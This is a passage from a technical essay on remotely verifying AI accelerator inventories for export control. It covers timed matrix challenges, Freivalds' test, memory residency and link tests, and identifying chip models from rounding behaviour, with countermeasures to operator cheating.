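With a limit of 12 seconds, an H100 passes and a single A100 or H20 fails by a wide margin. Neither weaker chip could finish in time even at its theoretical peak, so the result does not depend on the 70% assumption for those chips. The last column shows how many chips would have to share the work to pass if they could divide it perfectly.

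### Checking the answer

The simplest way to check the digest is to run the same chain on a reference chip and compare the two results. This takes about 10 seconds per challenge and catches an error anywhere in the chain. Each chip needs its own nonce, because otherwise one chip could compute the answer for all of them. Checking 10,000 chips would take one reference H100 about 28 hours, or an eight-chip server about three and a half. The inspector chooses the nonces, so they can do this work before the visit, provided the nonces stay secret until then.

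An inspector without an accelerator can use a test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It checks whether *C* really is the product of *A* and *B* without multiplying them:

1. The inspector picks a random column *r* of 32,768 zeros and ones.
2. The inspector computes *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), and separately *Cr*.
3. If *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ, the product is wrong.

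A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes each round with a probability of at most 1/2. This is because a wrong product has at least one wrong entry in some row of *C*, and that entry counts towards *Cr* only if the matching number in *r* is 1. Once the other numbers in *r* are fixed, the errors in that row can cancel out for at most one of the two possible values of the matching number, which the inspector chose at random. The probability that a wrong product passes every round is therefore at most 1/32 after five independent rounds and about one in a million after twenty.

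One round takes about 6*N*² operations, or roughly 6.4 billion for matrices of this size. That is about 11,000 times fewer than computing the product takes, so an ordinary computer can do several rounds in seconds.

The inspector must choose *r* only after the operator has committed to *C*, because an operator who knew *r* could construct a wrong *C* that passed. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), a cryptographic design that checks matrix products from an untrusted GPU, freezes the claimed product before drawing secret random columns. It also does the arithmetic modulo a prime number *p* and draws the entries of each column from all *p* possible values, which lowers the chance of missing an error in one round from 1/2 to 1/*p*.

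#### Rounding errors

Chips normally do AI arithmetic with rounded numbers, which causes trouble for both ways of checking. If two chips add the same 32,768 products in different orders, their totals may differ in the last digits even though neither has made a mistake. Freivalds' test would reject a correctly computed answer, because rounding would keep *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* from matching exactly.

One remedy is to accept small differences. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) measures the rounding error in matrix products on two Nvidia workstation cards, at different precisions and matrix sizes, to decide how large a difference to allow. A generous allowance would let a cheat use faster, less precise arithmetic and pass off the extra error as ordinary rounding.

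Allowing small differences does not work for the chain, because changing one bit of the first product completely changes its hash and all the later matrices. The chain therefore needs exact arithmetic. Monfared and colleagues suggest working modulo a large prime, but this does not suit Tensor Cores well, because they are built for numbers with few bits.

A simpler option is to fill the matrices with small whole numbers, say from −22 to 22. The largest possible total is then 32,768 × 22², or about 15.9 million. Tensor Cores can add up 16-bit products in a 32-bit format that represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly. If the chip keeps its running totals at full 32-bit precision, it never has to round, and any order of addition gives the same answer. The reference chip then doesn't have to be the same model as the chip under test, so an older accelerator could recompute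 the digest, though more slowly.

#### Sending the product

Freivalds' test requires sending all of *C*, whereas recomputing requires only the digest. One product is about 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry, or 4.3 gigabytes in the exact version, which uses 32 bits per entry. Sending one product over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 17 seconds at the smaller size and 34 at the larger, both longer than an H100 needs to compute all 100 products.

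The inspector can keep the transfer of the products out of the timed part. Within the time limit, the chip returns all 100 hashes, about 3 kilobytes in total. After the clock stops, the inspector picks five products at random, and the chip recomputes and sends them. The inspector checks that each one matches its hash and runs Freivalds' test on it.

An A100 at 70% of peak could finish only about 37 of the 100 products in 12 seconds and would have to fake the other 63. The chance that all five products picked for checking are among the 37 correct ones is about 0.6%. Computing part of every product would not help, because every product would then be wrong. The five transfers take almost three minutes, so this method is better suited to checking a sample of chips than a whole data centre.

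For routine checks, recomputing is the better choice because it involves almost no data. Rival states may also accept it more easily than other kinds of recomputation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss having an inspector re-run part of a country's declared AI work, which would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. They call this "a tall order". Random matrices contain no secrets, so each side can recompute the challenge on its own hardware.

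### How much genuine chips vary

The 12-second limit allows a genuine H100 to be about 18% slower than expected. Whether that margin is enough depends on how much chips of the same model vary in speed. Small manufacturing differences affect how fast each chip can run at a given power and temperature, and the chip adjusts its clock accordingly.

Older chips of the same model varied considerably in speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports a 9% variation in matrix-multiplication performance among 12 Nvidia V100s, in line with results from much larger clusters. *PAL* (2024), a study of how to schedule AI jobs on uneven hardware, reports that slow GPUs tend to stay slow and that temperature explains only part of the difference. Repeating the challenge would therefore not help a genuine chip that is inherently slow.

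Newer measurements give mixed support for timing tests. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested processors and GPUs in three clusters at a computing centre in Erlangen, Germany. Repeated results from the same component stayed within 1%, and nominally identical components differed by up to 5%. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) measured more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in Meta's data centres and found a much wider spread. Depending on the hardware and the task, matrix-multiplication times varied by 1.6% to 14% between GPUs, and by 1% to 6.5% between runs on a single GPU.

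The Meta figures are probably the better guide for an inspector, because they come from a large fleet in commercial use. An H100 that was 14% slower than expected would finish in about 11.6 seconds and pass. If the same chip was another 6% slower on a bad run, it would take about 12.3 seconds and fail. An inspector should therefore repeat the test after a narrow failure before treating the result as suspicious.

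#### Heat

Heat is a common reason for a slow run. When Golden and colleagues logged why GPUs changed clock speed during a matrix test, temperature limits accounted for 76% of cases. *Lit Silicon* (2025) shows that uneven heat within a server makes its GPUs run at different speeds, although the slowest GPU in one example was only the second hottest.

Faults can have a larger effect. *Green500* (2026) describes an energy-efficiency test in which the operators ran a standard benchmark 40 times on every server, with and without a pause for the GPUs to cool. Some servers slowed under sustained load, and the hardware vendor traced this to defective thermal pads, which carry heat away from the chip, on their H100s. These genuine chips might have failed a timed challenge. Comparing a run from cold with a run under sustained load could help an inspector recognise such a fault, since a weaker chip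 would miss the time limit in both runs.

#### Power limits

Operators can also slow a genuine chip deliberately, often for good reasons such as saving energy. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, but its owner can set a lower limit. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, 2026) multiplied matrices of 32,768 rows and columns on 16 H100s and 16 H200s under different power limits. Between 500 and 700 watts, each extra 100 watts improved performance by only about 10%, so an operator loses little by choosing a lower limit in this range.

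This loss matters for the challenge because two steps of 10% would lengthen the H100's run from 10.2 to about 12.3 seconds, just over the time limit. The experiment used 64-bit numbers, so the effect in 16-bit arithmetic may differ. Lower power limits may also widen the spread between chips, as in the V100 measurements, where the variation doubled from 9% at 300 watts to 18% at 150 watts.

The inspector should therefore ask the operator to restore the standard power limit before the test. If the operator refuses, the inspector cannot tell an energy-saving setting from a slower chip by timing alone.

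The numbers in the matrices also affect how much power the chip draws. Ujeniya and colleagues found that random data could draw up to 100 watts more than constant data, because more of the chip's transistors switch on and off. A limit based on a benchmark with constant data could therefore be too strict for the challenge, which uses random matrices.

#### Choosing the limit

The safest way to set the time limit is to run the exact challenge on many chips known to be genuine, in the range of conditions found in real data centres. If 300 such chips all finish in time, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of genuine chips would exceed the limit. Lowering that figure to 0.1% takes about 3,000 chips, more than most inspectors would own, so the data would probably have to come from the chipmaker or large cloud companies.

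A 17-second limit would rule out a single A100, which needs 32 seconds, but the operator could pass with two A100s sharing the work instead of three. To force the operator to use a fourth A100, the inspector would have to set the limit just below 10.7 seconds, and an H100 only 6% slower than expected would then fail.

### Several weaker chips together

The chain stops several chips from working on different products at once, but they can still split a single product by each computing some of its rows. Three A100s running at 70% of peak and sharing the work perfectly would finish in 10.7 seconds and pass.

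The inspector can't count on communication between the chips to slow the group down enough. Assuming the chips share the work perfectly is optimistic, because they have to exchange data between matrix products, and an inspector could make the exchange take longer by making every part of the next matrices depend on all of the last product. Within one server, however, the exchange would still be fast. At 900 gigabytes per second, the speed of the links between H100s, moving 4.3 gigabytes takes about 5 milliseconds, while three A100s need about 100 milliseconds to compute each product.

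Price is a better obstacle to using three A100s in place of a missing H100. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 and an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, so three A100s would cost at least as much as the H100 they replaced. But the operator needs them only for the 10 seconds of the test. If the inspector tests one register entry at a time, the operator could reuse the same three A100s for each missing H100.

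If every entry is tested at the same moment, the operator needs three hundred A100s to hide a hundred missing H100s. Any A100s on the register should be tested at that moment too, so that the operator cannot use them to stand in for H100s. An operator with a large stock of idle, unrecorded A100s could still pass, because no time limit that a genuine H100 can reliably meet would exclude them.

### Faster algorithms and lower precision

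The figure of 2*N*³ operations assumes the ordinary method of multiplying matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that divides each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block products instead of eight. Applying it again inside the blocks saves another eighth of the multiplications each time.

Strassen's method would not make a single A100 fast enough. Two levels of it would cut the time from 32.2 to about 24.7 seconds at best. Getting below the 12-second limit would take eight levels, and the extra additions would cancel out the time saved long before that. For two A100s, two levels would cut the time from 16.1 to about 12.3 seconds, just above the limit. A genuine H100 can use the same method, so the inspector can time the H100 with the fastest known algorithm and lower the limit to match.

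Lower precision is a bigger problem because it can double the speed. Whole numbers from −22 to 22 fit into 8 bits, and Tensor Cores process 8-bit whole numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. An A100 using 8-bit numbers would get exactly the right answer in 16.1 seconds at 70% of its theoretical peak, and in 11.3 seconds at the peak itself. The 12-second limit would exclude the A100 only because real chips run below their theoretical peak.

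The inspector can fix this by setting the 8-bit version as the challenge from the start. An H100 at 70% of peak would finish it in about 5.1 seconds, so a limit of 6 seconds would restore the original margin. More generally, the limit should be based on the fastest way to get the right answer on the recorded chip, so the inspector has to measure again whenever a chip maker or researcher publishes a faster method.

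### Newer and similar chips

A time limit excludes slower chips but not faster ones. A B200 could finish the original chain in about 4.5 seconds. Requiring a minimum time would not help, because a fast chip can wait before answering.

A B200 could even complete two chains in about 9 seconds and so answer for two H100s at once. The site would still have roughly the computing power on its record, since one B200 is slightly faster than two H100s together. But two H100s would be missing, which is what an export inspector wants to know. The timing would not reveal this, but checking each H100's signature on its result would, unless the operator had also copied the keys.

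The challenge also barely tests memory, the main difference between the H100 and the H200. Nvidia lists the same matrix rates for both, so an H100 could pass as the more expensive H200. In the Erlangen power tests, the H100 was slightly faster than the H200 at the same power limit, because the H200's memory uses more of the available power.

Multiplying large matrices takes a lot of arithmetic for every number the chip reads. In 16-bit form, each product takes about 11,000 operations per byte of data in its three matrices. An H100 can do only about 300 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, so its arithmetic circuits limit its speed and faster memory would make little difference.

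## Testing the memory as well as the arithmetic

An inspector therefore also needs a test that depends on memory to tell an H200 from an H100. No single number identifies a chip model. Chipmakers vary arithmetic speed, memory size, memory speed and the links between chips separately, so a weaker chip can match or beat the recorded one on some of these measures.

### The H100, H200 and H20 compared

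Nvidia's H100 data sheet covers both the SXM module, which shares a board with other accelerators, and the PCIe card, which fits an ordinary server slot. The H200 figures in the table also come from Nvidia. The H20 figures come from a press article, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit rate (teraFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Time to read 60 GB once |
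|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 18 ms |
| H100 PCIe | 756 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 30 ms |
| H200 SXM | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 12.5 ms |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 15 ms |

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. It matters most when a language model writes text, because the chip must reread the model's numbers from memory for each new token (a word or part of a word). If those numbers take up 70 GB and the chip serves one user, an H100 can produce at most about 48 tokens per second, an H20 57 and an H200 69. The H20's 19% lead over the H100 in this example is close to the "over 20%" that SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* reported for running language models. But the H20's slow matrix arithmetic makes it a weak chip for training.

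An inspector who tested only memory would therefore accept an H20 as an H100. The next table shows which substitutions each test detects, with the 12-second limit applied to the matrix challenge.

| Recorded chip | Chip presented | Matrix challenge | Memory size | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | H100 SXM | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| H200 | H20 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| H100 SXM | H20 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
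| H100 SXM | H100 PCIe | Fails narrowly | Passes | Fails |
| H20 | H100 SXM | Passes | Fails | Fails |

At 70% of peak, the H100 PCIe card would need about 13.3 seconds for the matrix challenge. This is only just over the limit, so a good card might pass. Its memory is 40% slower than the SXM module's, so a memory test would give the inspector a much clearer result.

### Measuring memory speed

To measure bandwidth, the inspector can have the chip read the same large block of data many times, mixing the data into a digest that depends on a nonce. A single pass over 60 GB would not help much over a network, because an H100 and an H200 differ by only about 5 milliseconds and ordinary network delays can vary by that much. A thousand passes take about 18 seconds on an H100 and 12.5 on an H200, while the network delay still counts only once.

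The mixing has to be simple, because an H100's ordinary circuits can do at most about 20 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte. If the digest needs more than that per byte, the inspector is timing arithmetic again. Real chips also fall short of their listed bandwidth, so the time limit should come from measurements on reference chips, as with the matrix challenge. The H20 is the hardest of these chips to tell from an H200 this way, because the H200's memory is only 20% faster.

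Memory size is easier to judge than speed, because genuine chips of the same model vary in speed but all have the same amount of memory. A missing 61 GB also causes a much longer delay than slightly slower memory does.

### The residency test

A chip's own report of its memory size is no better than a serial number, since it passes through the operator's software. The inspector can instead give the chip more data than a weaker chip could hold and check that the data really is in the accelerator's HBM. This is a residency test:

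1. The inspector fills most of the HBM with random data.
2. The inspector waits for a random time.
3. The inspector sends a nonce and starts a clock.
4. The chip reads the data at scattered positions, where each position depends on the nonce and on what the chip has just read, and mixes everything into a digest.
5. The chip returns the digest. The inspector stops the clock and compares the digest with the right answer.

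Random data doesn't compress, so a chip with less memory can't shrink it to fit. The scattered reads stop the chip from fetching the right pieces before it needs them.

The random wait helps expose an operator who uses one chip to answer for several register entries. Suppose the operator has one H100 for two entries and knows that the inspector will query the first at 10:00 and the second at 10:01. The operator can keep the second set of data in the server's main memory, called host memory, and load it into the H100 between the two queries. With random times, some queries would arrive too close together for the operator to load the data in time.

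The test relies on the difference in speed between HBM and the link to host memory. That link normally follows a standard called PCIe. Nvidia lists it at 128 GB/s for the H200, but this counts both directions, so data can enter the accelerator at 64 GB/s at most. Reading 60 GB takes:

- from an H100's own memory, 60 / 3,350 ≈ 0.018 seconds;
- from host memory, 60 / 64 ≈ 0.94 seconds.

The expected gap is therefore about 0.92 seconds, and a stopwatch on the other side of the world could detect it.

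For an H200, the inspector might load 130 GB of data, leaving about 11 GB for the chip's own software. A genuine H200 reads all 130 GB in about 27 milliseconds. An H100 could hold at most 80 GB and would have to fetch the other 50 GB from host memory, which takes 780 milliseconds. An H20 would have to fetch at least 34 GB, which takes 530 milliseconds.

The operator has to clear the memory first, so paid work stops during the test. Reloading a 130 GB model from host memory afterwards takes about two seconds. The operator must also undo any partitioning before the test. An owner can split one H200 into up to seven virtual GPUs with 18 GB each, and testing inside one of those would make a genuine chip appear to have far too little memory.

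### Measurements on real chips

In a February 2026 paper, Monfared and colleagues built a residency test and tried it on an H100. It was one of four probes, along with a hash puzzle, a delay function and a matrix puzzle, meant to measure how heavily an accelerator is being used without trusting its software or built-in counters. A probe takes longer when it shares a chip with a large AI job, so the delay reveals the job. The researchers were not trying to detect decoys and did not test one model of chip posing as another.

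The hash puzzle and the delay function ran on a T4, a small, older Nvidia data-centre GPU, with and without language models running alongside. A model using about 2 GB of memory slowed the hash puzzle moderately, and one using about 9 GB slowed it more. The delay function was affected by other work on the chip's ordinary circuits, and the matrix puzzle, which ran on the H100, by work on the Tensor Cores. An inspector who times any of these probes should therefore make sure the chip is otherwise idle, because a genuine chip that is busy will look like a weaker one.

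The residency test used 60 GB of random data, held in the H100's own memory in some runs and in host memory in others, for 550 measurements in all. The response times fell into two groups more than 350 milliseconds apart. The groups stayed separate when the test ran remotely, and when the chip read through the data beforehand as a warm-up.

This gap is hard to interpret. At 64 GB/s, only about 22 GB can cross the link in 350 milliseconds, so the chip can't have fetched all 60 GB in that time. "More than 350" may be a cautious description of a larger gap, or the challenge may have read only part of the data. The hashing may also have been slow. If computing the hash took about 0.6 seconds wherever the data was, and the chip hashed some pieces while fetching others, a transfer of 0.94 seconds would add only about 0.35. The hash used, Argon2id, was designed to be slow to compute in order to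 hinder password guessing. An inspector would want a lighter function, because time spent hashing can hide time spent fetching.

The team then ran language models beside the residency test. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needed more memory than the H100 had and pushed part of the test data out to host memory, and the answers became visibly slower. This result is the most relevant to decoys because a chip with too little memory would also have to move data out.

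In ten-minute runs with a language model working throughout, the hash puzzle and the delay function noticeably slowed the model, and all three computing probes raised power use. The residency test, which ran at random intervals of up to two minutes, had almost no effect on power or speed, but it takes up memory. Holding 60 GB of test data on an 80 GB chip leaves 20 GB for customers. The team intended this, because an operator who must keep the test data in place has little room for a hidden model. An inventory check needs the memory for only a few minutes, so it would be far less of a burden.

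Monfared and colleagues say their probes are not cryptographic proof of correct execution. They also leave setting time limits to future work and give no rates for false alarms or missed cases. The two groups of answers on one H100 were far apart, which is encouraging, but an inspector checking thousands of chips needs to know how often a genuine one will be slow. Finding this out would take measurements on many chips in ordinary data centres.

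### Faster links and borrowed memory

A faster link to host memory makes the gap smaller. Nvidia's Grace Hopper design connects the accelerator to the server's main processor at 900 GB/s, which Nvidia describes as seven times faster than PCIe. That ratio is correct only if both figures include traffic in both directions, so data can enter the accelerator at about 450 GB/s. Reading 60 GB from host memory then takes 0.13 seconds instead of 0.94, and the gap falls to about 0.12 seconds.

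Repeating the reads solves most of this problem. Ten passes over the data take about 0.18 seconds from the H100's own memory and 1.33 seconds over the faster link, so the gap is again more than a second. The inspector needs to know which kind of server the chip is in to set the right limit.

The operator could also store the extra data in a neighbouring accelerator. To pass off an H100 as an H200, they could put 50 GB there and fetch it over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between accelerators, in about 0.11 seconds. If the inspector fills the memory of every accelerator in the server at once, none has space for another's data.

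Filling every chip's memory at the same time also exposes a single chip answering for two entries. One H100 can't hold 60 GB for each entry, because the total of 120 GB exceeds its memory. An H200 has 141 GB, so it could stand in for two H100s. Raising the amount to 75 GB per entry prevents this, because two sets would need 150 GB.

### Regenerating the data

How the random data gets into the chip's memory affects what the test proves. The simplest method is for the chip to generate the data from a short seed. But an operator who has the seed can discard part of the data and regenerate it when the question comes. If the generator is fast, this could take less time than fetching the data from host memory.

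Cryptographers know this problem from proofs of space, in which a computer proves that it has set aside a large amount of storage. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) explains that the answering phase must be short, because otherwise the computer can expand the short description on the spot. Existing proofs of space are also poorly suited to accelerators. According to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), they need considerably more memory than they prove, with a proof of *m* memory requiring an amount proportional to *m* log *m*. A chip with 141 GB would have to leave much of its memory unproven. The usual security definitions also assume that the computer gets no outside help while answering, but a dishonest operator would use such help.

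The inspector can get round the problem by sending all the data. The inspector can generate it from a secret seed, so that it looks random to the operator, and keep only the seed to check the answers. Sending 130 GB to one chip takes 2.6 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, a common speed inside data centres, but over 17 minutes at one gigabit per second. For 10,000 H200s, the total is 1.3 million gigabytes, which takes about seven hours to send over a single 400-gigabit link. This method works better for an inspector who can connect a machine inside the building than for one working remotely.

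The other way is to make the data slow to generate. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes how engineers at the firm Amodo Design tried this with H200s, to prove that a server has overwritten all its memory. The method comes from *Software-Based Memory Erasure*. Each 32-byte piece of data is a hash of several earlier pieces, so to recover a discarded piece, a chip must first rebuild the pieces that went into it. The program keeps only the pieces that would take many hashes to rebuild and overwrites the rest as it goes, so it needs little extra memory.

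The number of hashes each piece must require depends on the time limit. In one example, the limit is 1 millisecond and a processor can compute 40.9 million hashes per second, so a cheat has time for 40,900. The team therefore made each piece require at least 65,536. Filling 130 GiB as a single structure would have taken about 61 hours, because the program had to compute roughly 2,000 times as many hashes as it kept. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks cut this time sharply, and samdorey estimates that filling one tray of a GB200 system would take 43 minutes, including host memory but not disks.

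That test asks for individual pieces of data, while the residency test asks for a digest of nearly everything. An accelerator can fetch one small piece from host memory in far less than a millisecond, so a quick answer proves that the data is somewhere in the server, but not that it is in HBM. Amodo's engineers deal with this by filling host memory as well. An inspector who wants to measure HBM alone should time a large read. This also eases the generation problem, because an H100 used as a decoy would have to rebuild 50 GB rather than one piece. If filling the memory takes ten minutes, rebuilding 38% of it takes nearly four minutes, far over the limit of less than a second.

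### Another chip of the same model

A second H200 could still answer in place of the first, and Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that their method allows a user to send the task to an identical GPU. This limit matters less for them because they want to know what a class of hardware is doing. They also check the model of chip using small rounding differences in its arithmetic, but they say this check can't distinguish two chips of the same model. To tie the result to a register entry, the inspector still needs the chip to sign the digest and the time with its own key.

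The test is therefore better used as one of several safeguards. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's draft design for arms-control agreements between rival states, lists "memory pinging" as an optional addition to devices that record network traffic. The design requires access controls, guards and building inspections to be in place first.

### Testing the links between accelerators

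Large AI models don't fit on one accelerator, so a server's value depends partly on how fast its accelerators exchange data. Some export versions differ from the original chip mainly in this speed. The A800, which Nvidia made for China, matches the A100 in arithmetic and memory, but its links run at 400 GB/s instead of 600 GB/s. Neither the matrix challenge nor a memory test would separate the two. Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* contrasts the A800's links with the H20's, which run at 900 GB/s, the same speed as the H100's. A link test would therefore distinguish an A800 from an A100, but not an H20 from an H100.

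A standard H200 server has eight accelerators on one board, each with a fast connection to every other. Lenovo Press gives their combined memory as over 1.1 TB. The inspector can test the whole group at once:

1. The inspector fills each accelerator with different random data and sends a nonce.
2. The nonce divides the eight accelerators into four pairs. Each accelerator sends 60 GB to its partner, which mixes the data into a digest as it arrives.
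3. The digests determine the order in which the accelerators read their data for the next exchange, so nobody can start it early.
4. The accelerators change partners and repeat this until each has exchanged data with all seven others.
5. The server returns the final digests, and the inspector checks them and the total time.

At 450 GB/s in each direction, one exchange takes 0.13 seconds and all seven take about 0.93. Suppose the operator has sold one accelerator and uses another in a different building, over a 400-gigabit network link. Every exchange includes that accelerator, and moving its 60 GB takes 1.2 seconds each time, so the total rises to 8.4 seconds. An operator who wants to answer from elsewhere must therefore move the whole server, not just some of its chips. If all eight accelerators are together in another country, they pass as easily as they would at the recorded site.

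A server with only one working accelerator does even worse. At 130 GB of data for each of the eight accelerators, the data for the other seven totals 910 GB. Even if host memory could hold it all, reading it once over PCIe would take about 14 seconds.

Some genuine servers would also fail. Nvidia also sells the H200 as a card for ordinary server slots and connects those cards by NVLink only in groups of two or four, so eight of them can't all exchange data at full speed. The register therefore has to record the type of server as well as the model of chip, and the inspector should compare each server with others of its type.

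## Recognising the model and the individual chip

Different chips can sometimes perform equally well on speed and memory tests. Three A100s sharing the matrix challenge can match one H100, and any H200 can match any other. To catch these substitutions, the inspector needs to know which model of chip did a calculation, and then which individual chip.

An inspector can identify a chip's model from how it rounds numbers, because chips of one model share a circuit design and the design determines the rounding. Rounding can't identify an individual chip, since two H200s running the same routine should return exactly the same bits. To tell individual chips apart, the inspector has to look at small manufacturing differences, which affect a chip's timing.

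### Why rounding differs between designs

As in the matrix challenge, rounding can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the 16-bit format common in AI. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, and then 1, gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which needs more digits than the format has, so it rounds back to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

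Nvidia's Tensor Cores add several products and the running total at once. The circuit lines up the numbers' binary places and cuts off everything below the last place it keeps. Chipmakers rarely document these details, so Khattak and Mikaitis worked them out for eleven Nvidia GPUs by testing each with specially chosen inputs (*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, 2025). The table shows their results for six data-centre models, including the L40S, which is less powerful than the H100. The places kept are counted from the largest number in the group.

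| Chip | Products added at once (16-bit) | Binary places kept (16-bit) | Binary places kept (8-bit floating point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | Not supported |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | Not supported |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| H100 and H200 | 16 | 25 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 25 |

An inspector can tell an A100 from an H100 with a very small calculation. Suppose the inspector asks the chip to add five products, one equal to 1 and the other four equal to 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. The exact total is 1 + 2⁻²³, about 1.00000012. An H100 keeps 25 binary places, so it includes the four small products and returns the exact total. An A100 keeps only 24, so it drops all four and returns exactly 1.

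When a chip multiplies two large random matrices, each entry of the product collects many such rounding errors. Together they form a pattern that a different design would almost certainly not produce by chance. The inspector can derive the matrices from a nonce and compare the product bit by bit with a reference chip's. The whole-number matrix challenge doesn't work here because it avoids rounding.

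Rounding identifies a chip's generation more reliably than its exact model. The H100, H200 and B200 round identically in 16-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit calculation distinguishes the B200 from the other two, but nothing in the table distinguishes an H100 from an H200, so the inspector still needs the memory test to tell them apart. Khattak and Mikaitis did not test the H20, but it is a cut-down H100 and probably rounds the same way, so the inspector would have to identify it by its speed in the matrix challenge.

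### Identifying hardware from an AI model's output

Researchers first used rounding to find out what hardware a remote AI service was running on. In 2021 Schlögl and colleagues searched for images so close to the boundary between two labels that a rounding difference would change which one the AI assigned. These images let them tell four models of ordinary processor apart, but *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the remote stage of their method succeeded only 28% of the time.

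Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to GPUs and language models. They asked each language model for random words and recorded the scores it gave to the possible next tokens. They then split each score into its sign, exponent and fraction, the three parts in which a computer stores such a number, and trained a classifier to recognise the hardware from them. When they knew which language model was running, the results were good:

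- With the same software on both, the classifier always told an A100 from an A6000, a workstation card.
- With three GPUs, two 16-bit number formats and three routines, it identified the right one of 18 combinations 83.9% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. It was always right in one number format, but right only 64% to 74% of the time in the other.
- In a set-up close to commercial use, it told an A40 from an L40 98.5% of the time, across a mixture of software settings.

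The method failed on two cards of the same generation, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. It was also much weaker on language models missing from its training data. When identifying only the number format, it was 23% to 60% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. This second weakness matters less to an inspector, who chooses the calculation and can run it on reference chips beforehand.

A more serious problem is that the classifier could separate the A100 from the L40S, even though Khattak and Mikaitis found that their Tensor Cores behave identically in both 16-bit formats. The difference must come from elsewhere, probably from the routines that the software chose for each chip. A large matrix product takes many passes through the Tensor Cores, and the routine determines how to divide the work and in what order to add the partial totals.

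The same chip can therefore produce more than one pattern. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that Schlögl and colleagues later traced differing results to auto-tuning, in which the software times several routines just before a calculation and picks the fastest. The choice of instruction can also matter. With one kind, an H100 converts 8-bit numbers to 16 bits and uses its 16-bit circuits, so it keeps more places than the table shows for 8-bit work.

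An operator controls the routines, so a pattern they produce is weak evidence about the chip. The inspector should specify the exact routine and the number of requests the chip handles together, which Zhang and colleagues found also changes the output. Once both are fixed, any remaining differences in output come from the circuits. The accuracy figures above therefore overstate how well rounding would work against a dishonest operator.

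Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a cloud provider could hide its hardware by flipping random bits in the output. This would not help an operator whose inspector expects an exact answer, because any flipped bit would make the answer wrong.

Counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits, gives another clue to the chip's model. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to make AI models run only on approved chips, and counted the cycles each GPU took for a fixed series of additions. An A100 took 307,289 and a GH200, which contains a Hopper accelerator, took 292,988. But the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 8000 both took 301,657, because Nvidia builds them from the same processor design. A fixed count is also no better proof than a serial number, and Clifford and colleagues warn that none of their methods is secure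 on its own.

### Imitating another chip's rounding

Software on a different chip can reproduce these patterns exactly. Badash and colleagues wrote a program that imitates three generations of Nvidia Tensor Cores on an ordinary processor, and it matched the real hardware on all 100,000 random products they tried. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) describes similar software for several generations of AMD accelerators, which use quite different methods of addition.

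A rounding test is therefore useful only with a time limit. On an Apple laptop processor, Badash and colleagues' program took about 47 seconds to imitate an H100 multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. An H100 running at 70% of its peak rate takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so the imitation is roughly 240,000 times slower.

The inspector can also use the imitation software, because they need to check only part of the answer. After the chip has committed to a whole product by returning its hash, the inspector can choose 1,000 entries at random and compute them in the software. For matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, this would take about 0.02 seconds at the speed Badash and colleagues measured. If even 1% of the entries in the product were wrong, the chance of the sample missing them all would be about 1 in 23,000. The inspector can take as long as necessary to check this sample, but the operator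 has to get every entry in the product right within the time limit.

This could close the gap in the matrix challenge. Three A100s can finish the challenge as quickly as one H100, but they round like A100s. To round like an H100, they would have to imitate its circuits in software, probably doing much of the work outside their Tensor Cores. Clifford and colleagues expect such imitation to be far less efficient than the real circuits, often by orders of magnitude. How much slower it would be on another accelerator is unknown, because Badash and colleagues left a GPU version of their program to future work. An inspector would want to measure the slowdown with a well-optimised program before relying on the time limit.

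Rare inputs might expose a poor imitation even without a time limit. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their software with real GPUs on up to ten million random inputs, but such tests can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. A user later reported a mismatch on GitHub, which led them to an undocumented rule for extremely small numbers. The public software now includes that rule. An inspector who knows of other such rules could use them to check chips, but each would stop being useful once it was published.

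### Manufacturing differences and DrawnApart

No factory makes two chips exactly alike. Wires and transistors vary slightly from chip to chip, so signals take different times to cross them. Engineers have long used these delays to recognise individual circuits. They call a circuit a physically unclonable function if its response to the same input differs from one chip to the next.

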